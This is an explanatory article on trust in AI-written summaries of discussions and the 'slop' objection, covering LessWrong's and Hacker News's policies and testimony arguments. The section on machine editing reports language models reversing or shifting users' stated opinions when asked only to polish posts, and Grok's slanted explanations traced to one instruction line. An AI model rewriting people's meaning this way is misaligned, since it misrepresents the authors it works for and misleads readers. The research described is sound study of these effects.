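# Trust in AI summaries of human discussion, and the "AI slop" objection to machine-written text

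## How machine summaries of discussions are made, and what people mean by slop

A machine summary is a condensed account, written by a language model, of what several people said. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to instructions; ChatGPT runs on one. Since 2023, forums, shops, social networks and governments have placed these summaries above, beside or in place of the primary text, meaning the original comments, posts and submissions. Summaries are appealing because few people will read four hundred comments to learn what a neighbourhood thinks of a road scheme. But many readers skip the summary and look for the comments, and many communities reject any machine-written text as "slop".

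Readers meet these summaries in four main settings. The widely used forum software Discourse can summarise a thread, or up to seven days of a chat channel. Social networks such as Weibo in China condense the posts on a topic. Amazon began summarising product reviews in 2023, followed by Google Maps in 2024 and later Apple's App Store, according to Maginative's *Apple is Bringing AI-Generated App Review Summaries to iOS 18.4*. Governments use language models on public consultations, in which officials ask citizens for written views on a policy. Horton (2025), in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*, reported that a British government tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in around two hours.

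### From comments to summary

Summarizing a discussion by machine takes four steps: collecting the comments, choosing among them, condensing them and displaying the result. Apple has published a full account of how it does this for app reviews.

The system first filters out reviews that contain spam, profanity or fraud. A language model then breaks each remaining review into statements, each about one topic and with one sentiment, such as "the app crashes when I upload a photo". Another model gives every statement a topic name, and the system merges names that mean the same thing.

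The system then chooses which topics to include, ranking them mainly by popularity and adjusting for balance, relevance, helpfulness and freshness. Apple gives low priority to topics outside the app itself, such as food quality in reviews of a delivery app. The selected statements must also fit the app's overall rating, so a serious complaint about a well-liked app is less likely to be selected. Another model uses these statements to write a paragraph of 100 to 300 characters, with at most three sentences. Human raters graded thousands of samples for safety, faithfulness to the reviews, style, and usefulness to someone deciding whether to download the app. Apple lists no separate grade for what a summary leaves out.

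Consultations follow the same steps with more sorting. In October 2025 Canada's industry department, ISED, asked the public about the country's next AI strategy, and over 11,300 people sent more than 64,600 responses to 26 questions. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the department had models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google read the submissions and identify common themes. People checked the categories at several stages. The UK government also has officials review the themes, and how its tool sorted responses into them, on a searchable dashboard.

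How a summary is displayed matters as much as how it is written. Discourse puts its summary at the top and bottom of a thread, with the date and the name of the model. It stores the summary and shows the same version to later readers, so the summary can fall behind a thread that is still growing. Administrators can have the software write summaries only on request or in the background, and a site's design can place one at the top of every thread, as a staff reply in *Using the Discourse AI plugin* explains. In a consultation with 64,600 responses, hardly anyone outside the department will open them, so the summary replaces the responses for nearly everyone.

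An extractive summary copies sentences or whole comments unchanged from the original, while an abstractive summary puts the main ideas into new sentences. *Utilizing Modern Large Language Models (LLM) for Financial Trend Analysis* (2025) describes these as the two standard techniques, and *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) notes that most summarising systems used to be extractive. Discourse has offered both. Its older feature picked out the "best" posts in a long thread by a score that combined likes, replies, reading time and bookmarks, as users worked out in the support thread *Summarize This Topic button*. Its newer feature uses a language model to write new prose. An abstractive summary can combine twenty similar comments into one line, which a selection of quotations can't do. But no one in the thread wrote its sentences, so a reader who doubts one has no obvious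 comment to check it against.

### A thread about a bicycle lane

Suppose a town forum is discussing a plan for a bicycle lane on Mill Road, and ten people comment.

| | Comment | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finally. Cycling on Mill Road is terrifying as it is. | 41 |
| 2 | Yes please. My kids could ride to school. | 35 |
| 3 | And where do customers park? The shops are struggling already. | 22 |
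| 4 | Shops in other towns did fine after the lane went in. There are studies on this. | 28 |
| 5 | Agree with the comment above. | 6 |
| 6 | It will be gridlock by Christmas. | 17 |
| 7 | Love it. Could they plant some trees along it? | 19 |
| 8 | I've driven the 14 bus down Mill Road for eleven years and I'm against this. The plan runs the lane between the bus stop and the pavement. Harbour Street, further along my route, has the same layout, and I've seen bikes hit two passengers as they stepped off my bus. One of them was blind. | 2 |
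| 9 | When does work start? | 4 |
| 10 | Just build it. | 12 |

A language model might well produce this: "Most commenters welcome the proposed bicycle lane on Mill Road, often because it would make cycling safer, including for children. A few worry about parking and traffic. Others suggested planting trees and asked when work would begin."

Nothing in the summary is false, and six of the ten do favour the lane, but it leaves out the bus driver, who gave the only eyewitness account of how this layout works in practice. Her comment could have been dropped at several points. It had two likes, so a system that selects comments by popularity would exclude it. Nobody else mentioned bus stops, so a system that ranks topics by frequency would put hers near the bottom. A model might also group her comment under "safety", where the other comments all favour the lane, and describe only the majority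 view. An extractive summary, which quotes comments directly, would also leave her out if it used the three most-liked comments, and would show only people in favour.

Someone who reads only the summary cannot tell who spoke, because a driver of eleven years and a passer-by both become "commenters". Nor can they tell how strongly people feel or how many feel that way, since "a few worry" could mean mild concern or alarm, among two people or twenty. A more serious loss is the evidence behind each comment. Comment 6 is a guess, comment 4 refers to research without naming any, and the driver was there. Her comment is testimony, a statement that a person makes and answers for and that gives others a reason to believe it. A neighbour can ask her which stop she means, but not if the summary reports her only as one of "a few".

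Real summaries lose such things as well. One member of the Discourse support forum tried the summary feature on a thread about a service outage and found that it left out the order of events and everything in the screenshots. In Canada, BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* criticised the government's results as sweeping takeaways with no weighting of the data. The news site's journalists then counted keywords in the submissions to learn how common each theme was, as they describe in *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*. They could do this only because the government had put the full data file online.

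### Where the word "slop" comes from

"Slop" first meant "soft mud", in the 1700s, and in the 1800s it came to mean food waste and then rubbish in general, according to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, trace it further back, to about 1400 and older words for dung and slime. They also searched archives of the message board 4chan, where the earliest post they found using the word dates from February 2010. Through the 2010s, people there and on similar forums used "slop" for films and other culture that they thought lazy and all alike. People then applied it to the output of the new image generators, and Scientific American dates references to AI slop to 2022 at the latest.

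The term then appeared in print. O'Toole (2024), in *Word*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, cites "AI-generated slop" from a *Rolling Stone* article of 27 January 2024. The term became popular that May, starting with a complaint about machine summaries. A user of X wrote that every Google search now started with "a wall of LLM slop" (LLM is short for large language model), referring to the machine-written overviews that Google had begun to show above some search results (One Man and His Blog, *An unstoppable tide of server-generated slop*, 2024). On 6 May another user, deepfates, predicted that "slop" would enter the dictionary as a term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email.

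Two days later the programmer Simon Willison took up the idea in a blog post, *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024). He wrote, "Not all promotional content is spam, and not all AI-generated content is slop". He counted AI-generated content as slop if someone had generated it mindlessly and thrust it on a person who had not asked for it. He has since shortened this on his site to "both unrequested and unreviewed".

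Spam and slop are both produced in bulk, and usually nobody asked for either. Spammers want a sale or a click, and they may write every word by hand. Slop doesn't have to promote anything, and people object to it because nobody took care over it. The two can overlap, and Willison proposed the word "slom" for spam made with AI tools.

Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense of "slop" in June 2025. On 14 December, Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year, defining it as "digital content of low quality" that is usually mass-produced with AI. Its editors described the word's tone as "less fearful, more mocking" than most talk of AI threats. The American Dialect Society also chose "slop" on 9 January 2026, after more than three hundred people took part in its deliberations and vote. Zimmer (2026) reported in *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"* that the society had considered "AI slop" a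 year earlier, but that by 2025 "slop" could stand alone because people understood that it referred to AI.

### Two objections under one word

Both definitions describe slop as low in quality, but people often use the word for something else. Making Science Public's *From sloppers to slopocalypse* (2026) records a shift towards using "slop" as "a shorthand for any AI-generated content". In Deseret News's (2025) coverage of Merriam-Webster's choice, the company's president, Greg Barlow, thought the word showed that people "want things that are real". He was talking about where a thing comes from, and even a very good imitation would not be real in that sense.

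Li and Banks found both uses in 516 Reddit posts and comments about AI slop, most of them about images and video. The most common complaints, 108 in all, were about visible flaws such as merged bodies and distorted faces. Another 39 were about falsehoods, and 35 objected that no human had made the work, regardless of how it looked. Some posters who approved of the message in one AI-generated picture still wanted a human artist to redraw it.

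Applied to summaries, these are two separate objections. Anyone can test "this summary is wrong" against the thread, and a better model or a careful editor can fix the error. "This text should not be here" concerns where the text came from, where it appears and whether people agreed to it, so making the summary more accurate doesn't answer it. If the forum corrects its summary to include the bus driver, she has no further complaint about the facts, but a neighbour who never wanted a machine's account above the discussion still objects. Moving the uncorrected summary behind a button would satisfy the neighbour but still leave the driver out. People often conflate the two objections, as they did in 2025 when arguing over a trial of machine summaries on Wikipedia.

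Even the complaint about quality is hard to define. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had three copy-editors judge the same news articles and short answers. The editors often highlighted the same passages as faulty, but they agreed on whether a whole text was slop hardly more often than chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 between pairs of editors. Kappa exaggerates disagreement when one label is uncommon, but a measure that corrects for this reached only 0.21. The team also notes that human writing can read as slop.

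Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that anyone will draw a firm boundary around slop. They say most slop looks competent but has little substance, takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and is suited to mass production. Even a good thread summary has the last two features. Under Willison's definition, whether a summary is slop depends on the setting. A reader who presses a button has asked for the summary, but a summary that appears unchecked at the top of every thread is slop even if every sentence in it is true.

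### Trust and reliance

Trust is what readers say they believe about a source, while reliance is whether they act on it without checking. A resident who tells a pollster that she has no faith in machine summaries may still rely on one completely, voting for the lane after reading only three sentences about Mill Road. A moderator may trust the summaries but rely on them little, opening each thread before closing it. Researchers can measure trust with a survey, but they can measure reliance only from a record of behaviour, such as whether people click through to the comments.

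Discourse warns that its summaries "may not be 100% accurate" and advises readers to check them carefully. But to check whether a summary has left out the bus driver, a reader has to go through all ten comments, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

People who disagree about machine summaries, or other machine-written text, mostly start from one of four views. The first is that readers of a discussion want to hear from a person who saw or thought the thing and will answer for it. The second is that machine text takes little work to generate but more to read and check, an effort asymmetry that shifts work onto readers and wears communities down. The third, held by defenders of the technology, is that people should judge a text by its content and use, whoever or whatever wrote it. The fourth is that readers and communities should decide for themselves, so they should know when a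 machine wrote a text and be free to refuse it.

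## The view that readers want a person behind the words

Behind the bus driver's comment is a person who can answer questions about it, and if she made it up, people in the town will remember. The fullest argument that readers need such a person, and that machine text has none behind it, comes from LessWrong, a forum for long essays about reasoning and AI. There TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argued in four steps:

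1. People who share words with each other care mainly about the thinking that produced the words.
2. As of 2025, machine text has no such thinking behind it.
3. Machine text therefore cannot do the job that human text does in communication.
4. So nobody should share it as if a person had written it, and readers would be unwise to read it that way.

TsviBT defends the first step against the objection that readers have only the words, so differences in how two authors think seem to make no difference to readers if the published words are the same. TsviBT replies that how a reader should take a text depends on where it came from. An engineer who writes "the bridge is unsafe" gives readers a reason to stay off the bridge, but a program that prints the same sentence by stringing words together at random does not.

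Readers can also do things with an author that they can't do with a text alone. They learn which authors to believe on which subjects, such as mathematics or people. They ask for examples and definitions, and what the author is still unsure of. They also trace claims to their source, which TsviBT illustrates with a story about gossip. David wants to shut Alice out of a group because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat. But Carol and Bob both heard it from Eve, so David has only one source. TsviBT thinks machine text makes this tracing impossible because it consists of "unsourced quasi-consensus glosses", which are statements that sound like common knowledge but can't be traced to anyone.

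The second step is the most vulnerable to progress in AI. TsviBT means that after the text appears, nobody continues the thinking by running the experiment, noticing the contradiction or posting a correction. An early commenter compared language models to players in a live-action role-playing game. The commenter suggested that a model playing an author might do real thinking, since the characters in one such game had worked out a logic puzzle together despite having no beliefs of their own. TsviBT answered that current models could not. He also argued that whatever models can do, and even if they have minds, what they write is not the testimony of the person who posts it.

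TsviBT proposes a practical test for anyone about to post machine text. If it contains something surprising that they haven't investigated, they don't know enough to post it. If they have investigated, they could write something better themselves, and if nothing in it is surprising, there is little reason to post it. The claim that investigating is enough to write something better is doubtful, since someone can know a subject well and write badly, or write badly in English. TsviBT would still prefer that person's clumsy version, because he could ask about whatever was unclear.

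### Giving one's word

Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, separates believing a speaker from believing a statement. A neighbour's wet umbrella is evidence of rain whether or not she wants anyone to notice it. If she says that it is raining, she offers a different kind of reason. She takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and on Moran's account this is what makes her words a reason to believe it. Philosophers call this the assurance view of testimony. In practice, a listener who repeats the claim can also refer anyone who doubts it back to her.

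A rival account, the staking view, holds that listeners believe speakers because they can see that the speakers are risking their reputations. TsviBT draws on both accounts, since he wants authors to stake their reputations and to answer questions. A language model can have a track record, and someone could publish its error rate, as people do for medical tests, which would be good evidence about its output. But the model makes no promise to anyone and has no standing in the town to lose.

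This verdict partly follows from how philosophers set up theories of testimony. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, notes that accepted theories commonly rule out testimony from speaking technology and describes their assumptions as anthropocentric. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, take the less sweeping position that machine "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. On this view, an author can give readers grounds to rely on a machine's paragraph by taking responsibility for it.

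Readers need the person who answers for a text to also know whether it is true. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) points out that accepting responsibility for a claim does not supply the grounds for it. A forum administrator who signs a summary without opening the thread, for example, has agreed to take the blame for any errors but does not know whether there are any.

### How LessWrong turned the argument into rules

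LessWrong's moderators had begun asking authors to take responsibility for machine text some months before TsviBT's essay. Their *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, from 2025, let established users write with a language model if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, authors were expected to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or 20 minutes on a post of 1,000 words, which is long enough to read it several times and edit it heavily. They had to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. Unedited machine text could go into a labelled section that readers click to open. First-time authors could not use any machine text.

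The rule about style turned this into something close to a ban, and the moderators later admitted that they had enforced it mostly on newcomers. In March 2026 they announced new rules in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Machine text now goes into a visibly different block labeled with the model's name. This includes text that a model wrote and a person edited, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. Light editing, research help and code are exempt. An AI detector, which estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote a text, automatically rejects posts that score too high outside these blocks.

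The announcement quotes TsviBT's four steps but drops the second as unnecessary: "It is merely sufficient that someone else produced the text." The moderators compare machine text to plagiarism, which denies the original author credit and also misleads readers about what the poster believes. A reader may ask why the poster is so confident of a claim and learn that the poster didn't write the sentence and isn't confident at all. This version of the argument still works if models turn out to think. But it applies equally to text by a speechwriter or a heavy-handed human editor, which nobody puts in a marked block.

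One moderator partly disagreed, worrying less about false "I" statements than about breaking every author's implicit promise that each sentence is interesting and worth adding to the conversation, whether or not it is the author's own opinion. This moderator wanted the AI-written blocks to look like quotations, so that someone skimming over lunch would not mistake them for the body of the post. On this view, even an accurate, impersonal paragraph can break the promise if nobody judged it worth readers' time.

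Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected from the opposite position. He often dictates a complete rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his past writing, and edits the result until he is happy with it. As he read the rules, he would have had to mark four of his popular posts in a format that he took to mean "LLM slop which you should ignore". He said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. He suggested a tag showing how much a model had contributed.

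The reply was that such a tag would miss the purpose of the policy. LessWrong authors often write things like "I was surprised by X", and if a model has made up some of these, readers can't tell from a "50% AI written" label which surprises were real. Nanda then proposed declaring that he stood by the text as much as if he had written it himself. The moderator who answered agreed that this was roughly the right standard but didn't trust people to apply it, because even well-regarded users kept getting it wrong.

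The moderators relented on Nanda's own posts. They had not had dictation in mind, they counted lightly cleaning up a transcript as light editing, and all four posts had scored 0.0 on the detector. One moderator added that the result is fine if the author could be asked "Why are you so confident?" without having to disown the text. The written rule concerns who produced the words, but in a hard case the moderators asked whether the author could answer for the words, which is closer to Sparrow and Flenady's position.

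On his blog, Simon Willison (2026) writes all text himself if it expresses opinions or uses "I". He may let a model draft software documentation, but he removes reasons the model invented, such as a claim that a design makes the code easier to maintain. That claim describes somebody's intention even though it doesn't use "I", and only that person can know whether it is true.

### Whether machine editing changes what an author means

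LessWrong's strictness about editing rests partly on the factual claim that models change the meaning of a text as they polish it and that authors fail to notice. Three studies from 2026 bear on this. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal et al., 2026) tested nine language models, which were told to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while keeping the user's voice and meaning. The posts to be improved were real Twitter posts that earlier researchers had labelled as for or against a topic such as feminism or atheism. Software then scored each original and each rewrite from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

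Among rewrites that stayed on the author's side of the question, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, moved posts towards "in favour" on five of the six Twitter topics and against atheism on the sixth. Other rewrites changed sides, as the table shows for Gemma and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the one proprietary model in the study.

| Topic | Model | "Against" posts that became "in favour" | "In favour" posts that became "against" |
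|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | Gemma 3 12B | 60.8% | 0.4% |
| Feminism | GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | Gemma 3 12B | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| Acknowledging climate change | GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Atheism | Gemma 3 12B | 1.3% | 19.3% |
| Atheism | GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Some of these reversals come from missed irony. One post mocked alarm about cracking ice and ended with the hashtag "climatechangehoax". Another model in the study turned it into an earnest announcement of new research on thinning ice, with the hashtag "ClimateAction".

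The scoring software classified about 87% of the Twitter posts correctly, so some of the reversals will be scoring errors, and the team had no human readers check the results. Random errors would not be so lopsided. Software that scored polished prose as approval could produce a lopsided result, but then Gemma's polishing should have made posts look friendlier to atheism, and it made them look less friendly. GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma on most topics, though nearly one in five is still a lot for someone who asked only for a better-written post.

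People who write with AI would presumably notice if it reversed their opinion, but *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that smaller shifts remain. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. A model wrote its own version from each person's rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the person was asked to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own. Other people then read both versions without knowing that AI might be involved. They rated the writers as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident, when they read the machine-assisted text. A new group of writers, who were warned that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, edited no more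 often than the first group.

These results support TsviBT's first step in one respect, because readers did use the text to form a picture of the person behind it. In a follow-up game with real money, readers entrusted slightly more to writers whose paragraphs were machine-assisted. But about half of the writers who preferred the machine's version said that it expressed their opinion better than their own had. They may have been right, or they may have approved a fluent paragraph without much thought because they had little at stake, and the study can't fully separate the two. When asked in general terms, the same writers mostly disliked the idea of AI making them look more extreme.

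A language model's effect on an essay seems to depend on how much of the writing the author hands over. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a language model. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who had it write much of the essay than among people with no model, and these heavy users felt the result was less in their own voice. Those who used it mainly for information or advice wrote essays much like the control group's. Participants chose how heavily to use the model, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

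The same team also gave models 86 student essays from 2021, with an expert's feedback on each, and asked for various kinds of revision. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, a model could change an essay's conclusion. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for them. The model changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps". When asked for minimal edits, the models still removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns, part of a general move away from first-person writing.

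A human editor can distort a text too, but thousands of authors don't usually share one editor. Tsirtsis and colleagues worked out what might happen when they do. In their model, each person repeatedly averages their own starting opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions that their friends appear to hold. The machine edits what the friends appear to hold, keeping a share m of the real opinion and replacing the rest with its own neutral point. If everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence each other equally, the average opinion eventually moves by

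(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

times the shift that a single round of editing would cause. Suppose λ is 0.3 and m is 0.8, the population starts at 0.4 and the machine's neutral point is 0.7. One round of editing moves the average by 0.06. The long-run shift is about 0.095, or 1.6 times as much, because people respond to edited opinions and a machine then edits their responses.

In simulations on a network of about 81,000 Twitter users, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. These figures come from a mathematical model, and the team did not measure real opinions on a live platform. Still, a reader who counts fifty posts as fifty independent opinions may be counting one model's leaning many times, just as David counted Eve twice in the gossip about Alice.

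### Facts, mixed drafts and careless people

Defenders of machine text can fairly say that in much of their reading, people want correct information and don't care who wrote it, as when they look up the boiling point of water. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people already treat an AI system's factual statements as testimony, checking them and looking for corroboration as they would with a person's. TsviBT answers that most of what people tell each other is hard to check, including expert judgements and personal stories, and that models are much less likely than people to respond with "I don't know".

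Each point is right about a different kind of statement. The date of the Battle of Hastings is in thousands of books, so it hardly matters who states it. The driver's word may be the only record of what happened at a bus stop on Harbour Street. A report of someone's opinion is true only if that person holds it. Online discussions contain all three kinds of statement, but people seldom open a thread about a road scheme for facts they could look up.

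A second difficulty is that few texts come entirely from a person or entirely from a machine. TsviBT accepts this and says his objection weakens as the author changes more of the machine's draft. LessWrong counts suggestions for scattered sentences as light editing, and rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs as heavy editing. Any such distinction will be wrong for some texts. One user told the moderators in 2025 that Claude, Anthropic's model, did 40% to 50% of their thinking and could turn it into "normal speak". In one discussion, this user's comment written with Claude had 13 upvotes and the one written without it had one. Two comments prove very little, but a rule against such help could keep readers from ever hearing the testimony of someone who struggles to be understood.

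People also post things they haven't thought through. One LessWrong user said the aim was for authors never to reread their text and find that it wasn't what they meant. Another replied that "pure human writing does not meet this bar", and was told that machine writing was much worse. Careless people also fail TsviBT's own standard. He admits that he passed on the news that someone had decoded the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an unknown script, before he learned that such announcements appear every few weeks.

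The difference is that TsviBT's friends could hold the Voynich story against him and discount what he told them next time. An author who says "the AI wrote that bit" is trying to escape that kind of accountability, and TsviBT compares this to falsifying one's accounts. But politicians answer for speeches that other people wrote, and few people find this strange. An author can likewise answer for a model's words, provided that the author has read them properly and knows whether they are true. TsviBT's objection then applies only to authors who haven't done this, which is a narrower claim than his title suggests. It still has some force, since most of the writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues approved the machine's paragraph without changing a word.

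### Who answers for a summary

A summary reports other people's testimony, so a reader may wonder both whether the bicycle lane would be dangerous, which the driver can speak to, and whether the thread contains what the summary reports. A club secretary who writes the minutes of a meeting answers for them, and members can correct them at the next meeting. But when a forum generates a summary automatically, the summary can appear above the thread before anyone has read it.

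Philosophers call speech on someone else's behalf "proxy assertion". *Chatting with Bots* (2024) discusses the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The girl does the talking, but the father is responsible for what she asks for. Responsibility is easy to assign here because it is obvious who sent her. For a forum summary, the responsible party could be the commenters, the administrator who switched the feature on, the company that made the forum software or the developer of the model. None of them chose the summary's sentences or necessarily knows that they exist.

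The commenters are the worst candidates to answer for a summary, though readers may well blame them for it. Sparrow and Flenady warn that AI can lead to people being held responsible for claims they never made. If a summary of the Mill Road thread read "a bus driver opposes cycling provision", the driver's neighbours might quarrel with her, although she objected only to one layout. The administrator is a better choice, but would have to compare the summary with the thread. In a consultation, officials who check the themes against the responses can answer for at least that part of the report.

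European law contains a similar idea. Tsirtsis and colleagues explain that under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who publishes machine-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that a machine produced it. This duty doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. An accountable editor can therefore take the place of a label. An unreviewed summary has no such editor, and a vague warning that it may contain mistakes doesn't provide one.

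Platforms can also shape these texts more than readers realise. The same researchers recreated the "Explain this post" feature on X, in which xAI's model Grok adds context to a user's post. They tested it on 78 posts about abortion, half from each side, which produced 1,170 statements. For posts that supported abortion rights, 35% of the statements supported the author's position and 10% opposed it. For posts against abortion, more than half supported the author's position and 4% opposed it. The researchers traced the imbalance to one line in X's instructions, which told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Without that line, the imbalance was no longer statistically significant. The posts dated from 2016 and covered one subject, so the result may not hold for other posts. In this case, though, responsibility for the slant is clear, because someone at the company chose that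 line.

Suppose the Mill Road summary does mention the driver's evidence, as "some users said that the lane could endanger bus passengers". This wording keeps her point but replaces "I've seen" with "said", and it turns two collisions that happened into a possible danger. A summary can also make one source look like several. The person who wrote comment 5 only agreed with comment 4, but a summary might read "several commenters pointed to research".

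American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is broadly a statement made outside the court and offered as proof that what it asserts is true. *Assertion and Hearsay* notes that the statement must be an assertion to count. Courts exclude hearsay largely because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. A reader of a machine summary is in a worse position than a court listening to a second-hand witness, because the court can at least question the witness about what he heard and from whom.

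None of this rules out a clearly labelled summary. TsviBT objects to sharing machine text as if someone had written it, and a summary that carries the model's name isn't presented as anyone's testimony. Readers can check a claim that six of ten commenters favour the lane by counting the comments themselves. A summary is more of a problem when it replaces comments containing things that only one person knows. It could then attribute the account to that person: "One commenter, who says she has driven the 14 bus for eleven years, reports seeing bikes hit two passengers on Harbour Street." If the sentence has a provenance link, meaning a link to its source comment, a reader who doubts the story can go and ask her about it.

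## The view that machine text shifts work onto readers and wears communities down

This objection concerns readers' time, so it would remain even if someone took responsibility for every machine-written text. An author can check a machine's draft, stand by all of it, and still post more than anyone has time to read.

A language model can write 600 words in about a minute. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to read them, so 100 readers spend a little over four hours in total. They would spend just as long on 600 words that took a person an hour to write, but in that hour an author with a language model can post about 60 such texts. If 100 people read them all, they will spend 250 hours in total.

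Checking a claim takes longer than reading it. If ten of the 100 readers each spend 15 minutes checking a claim, they add 150 minutes to the total. The author could have saved them most of that time by checking the claim before posting.

The same arithmetic can favour readers when the machine text is a summary. A 12,000-word thread takes 50 minutes to read, and a 600-word summary saves 47.5 of them for anyone who would otherwise have read it all. Even if nine in ten readers went on to read the whole thread, the group would still save a little time overall. This counts only reading time, not whatever the summary left out. It also assumes that the summary replaces something longer, whereas a 600-word machine-written comment in the thread adds to what people have to read.

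### Effort as a sign of worth

Readers used to decide whether to read a text by how it looked. A long, tidy reply suggested that its author had spent hours on it, which people with nothing to contribute seldom do. Economists call this a costly signal, which works only while faking it takes too much effort to be worthwhile. It was never very reliable, since cranks also write at length. But now that anyone can generate a fluent page in a minute, fluency no longer shows that the author spent any time on it.

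Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed 15 volunteer Reddit moderators. One, who moderated a forum about the video game Elden Ring, dismissed AI-generated posts as "low effort content" and thought they discouraged people from posting their own work.

The faults that make a text slop are often hard to see at a glance. Shaib and colleagues asked 19 people, including writers, journalists, linguists and AI researchers, to define slop. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors and seven repetition. Copy-editors then marked the faults in news articles and short answers. Irrelevance best predicted whether they would call a text slop, followed by thin content and an unsuitable tone. In the short answers alone, factual errors and poor structure mattered most.

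All three editors objected to an irrelevant passage about Roman physicians treating injured gladiators and to a quotation credited to the wrong person. A reader notices bad spelling in seconds, but has to follow the article to see that the passage doesn't belong and look up the quotation to find that the attribution is wrong.

Software was little help in identifying slop. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the editors' guide, it labelled 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors labelled 34%. It caught only about one in eight of the texts that the editors had labelled as slop. Part of the failure is due to the vagueness of the word, since the editors also disagreed with each other.

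### How Hacker News came to write down its rule

Moderators of Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion forum popular with programmers, banned generated comments for years without putting the ban in the site's guidelines. In 2025 the moderator who posts as dang pointed users to statements he had made in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and in 2022. He was reluctant to make the ban a formal guideline because he thought it arguably followed from the existing ones, the subject was changing fast, and users were coping well on their own.

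By December 2025 some users wanted a written rule against pasted AI answers. A user called embedding-shape complained, in *Should "I asked $AI, and it said" replies be forbidden*, about people who answer a question by pasting in what Gemini or another model told them. The post drew 962 points and 185 comments. Several commenters compared these replies to pasting in the first result of a web search, which anyone could have found on their own. Another defended them in threads about AI, where a pasted answer is evidence of what a model can do.

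Users then argued about whether the ban needed to be on the guidelines page. A user called tptacek compared the site to a common-law system, with the guidelines as the constitution and the moderators' comments as precedents. He warned that nobody reads a long list of rules, and that people quibble over the wording of any rule that is listed. Another user, embedding-shape, replied that newcomers couldn't know about an unwritten rule until they broke it, and wouldn't learn from a downvote what they had done wrong.

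The moderators added the rule to the guidelines in March 2026. It covers AI-edited comments as well as generated ones, which surprised people who use a model only to correct their English. dang explained that he had included editing to protect these people. He had seen many users run a comment through ChatGPT to fix the grammar and then get attacked by other users for posting machine text. He worried most about people who were unsure of their English, and about disabled users.

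One user asked whether looking up a synonym with an AI would count as editing. Another, who used a model mainly to catch typos, pointed out that nobody notices when this goes well. Moderators notice only the comments that still sound machine-written, so they may overestimate how often AI editing spoils a comment. dang accepted that the rule had grey areas and said the spirit of the site's rules mattered more than their exact wording.

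The rule has been hard to enforce. In mid-2026 dang told one user that several of their posts had been "classified as genai" (generative AI), and admitted that it was impossible to be sure. He said the moderators had to use imperfect measures because the site was "getting inundated" and its users felt strongly, but he gave no figures. When he looked into similar cases, he found that most of the users had used a grammar checker or similar tool that they didn't think of as AI editing. If he is right, moderators often enforce the rule against the people it was meant to protect.

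### "Just show me the prompt"

The rule covers comments, and the site had no equivalent for linked articles. But readers had begun answering machine-written articles with "just show me the prompt", meaning the instructions the author typed into the model. In the summer of 2026, dang reported that this reply had become so common that he kept a list of examples, which he sends to authors who ask why users flagged their articles.

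The demand to see an author's prompt rests on two possibilities. If the model only reworded and padded what the author typed, the prompt contains everything the author had to contribute. A 40-word prompt takes ten seconds to read, so 100 readers would spend 17 minutes on it instead of the 250 minutes the full article takes. If the model added facts and arguments of its own, readers could have put the same question to a model themselves. This argument overlooks authors who spend hours questioning the model, rejecting drafts and supplying material, and so have no single prompt to show. One commenter objected that the text these authors end up with is far from anything a model would write unprompted.

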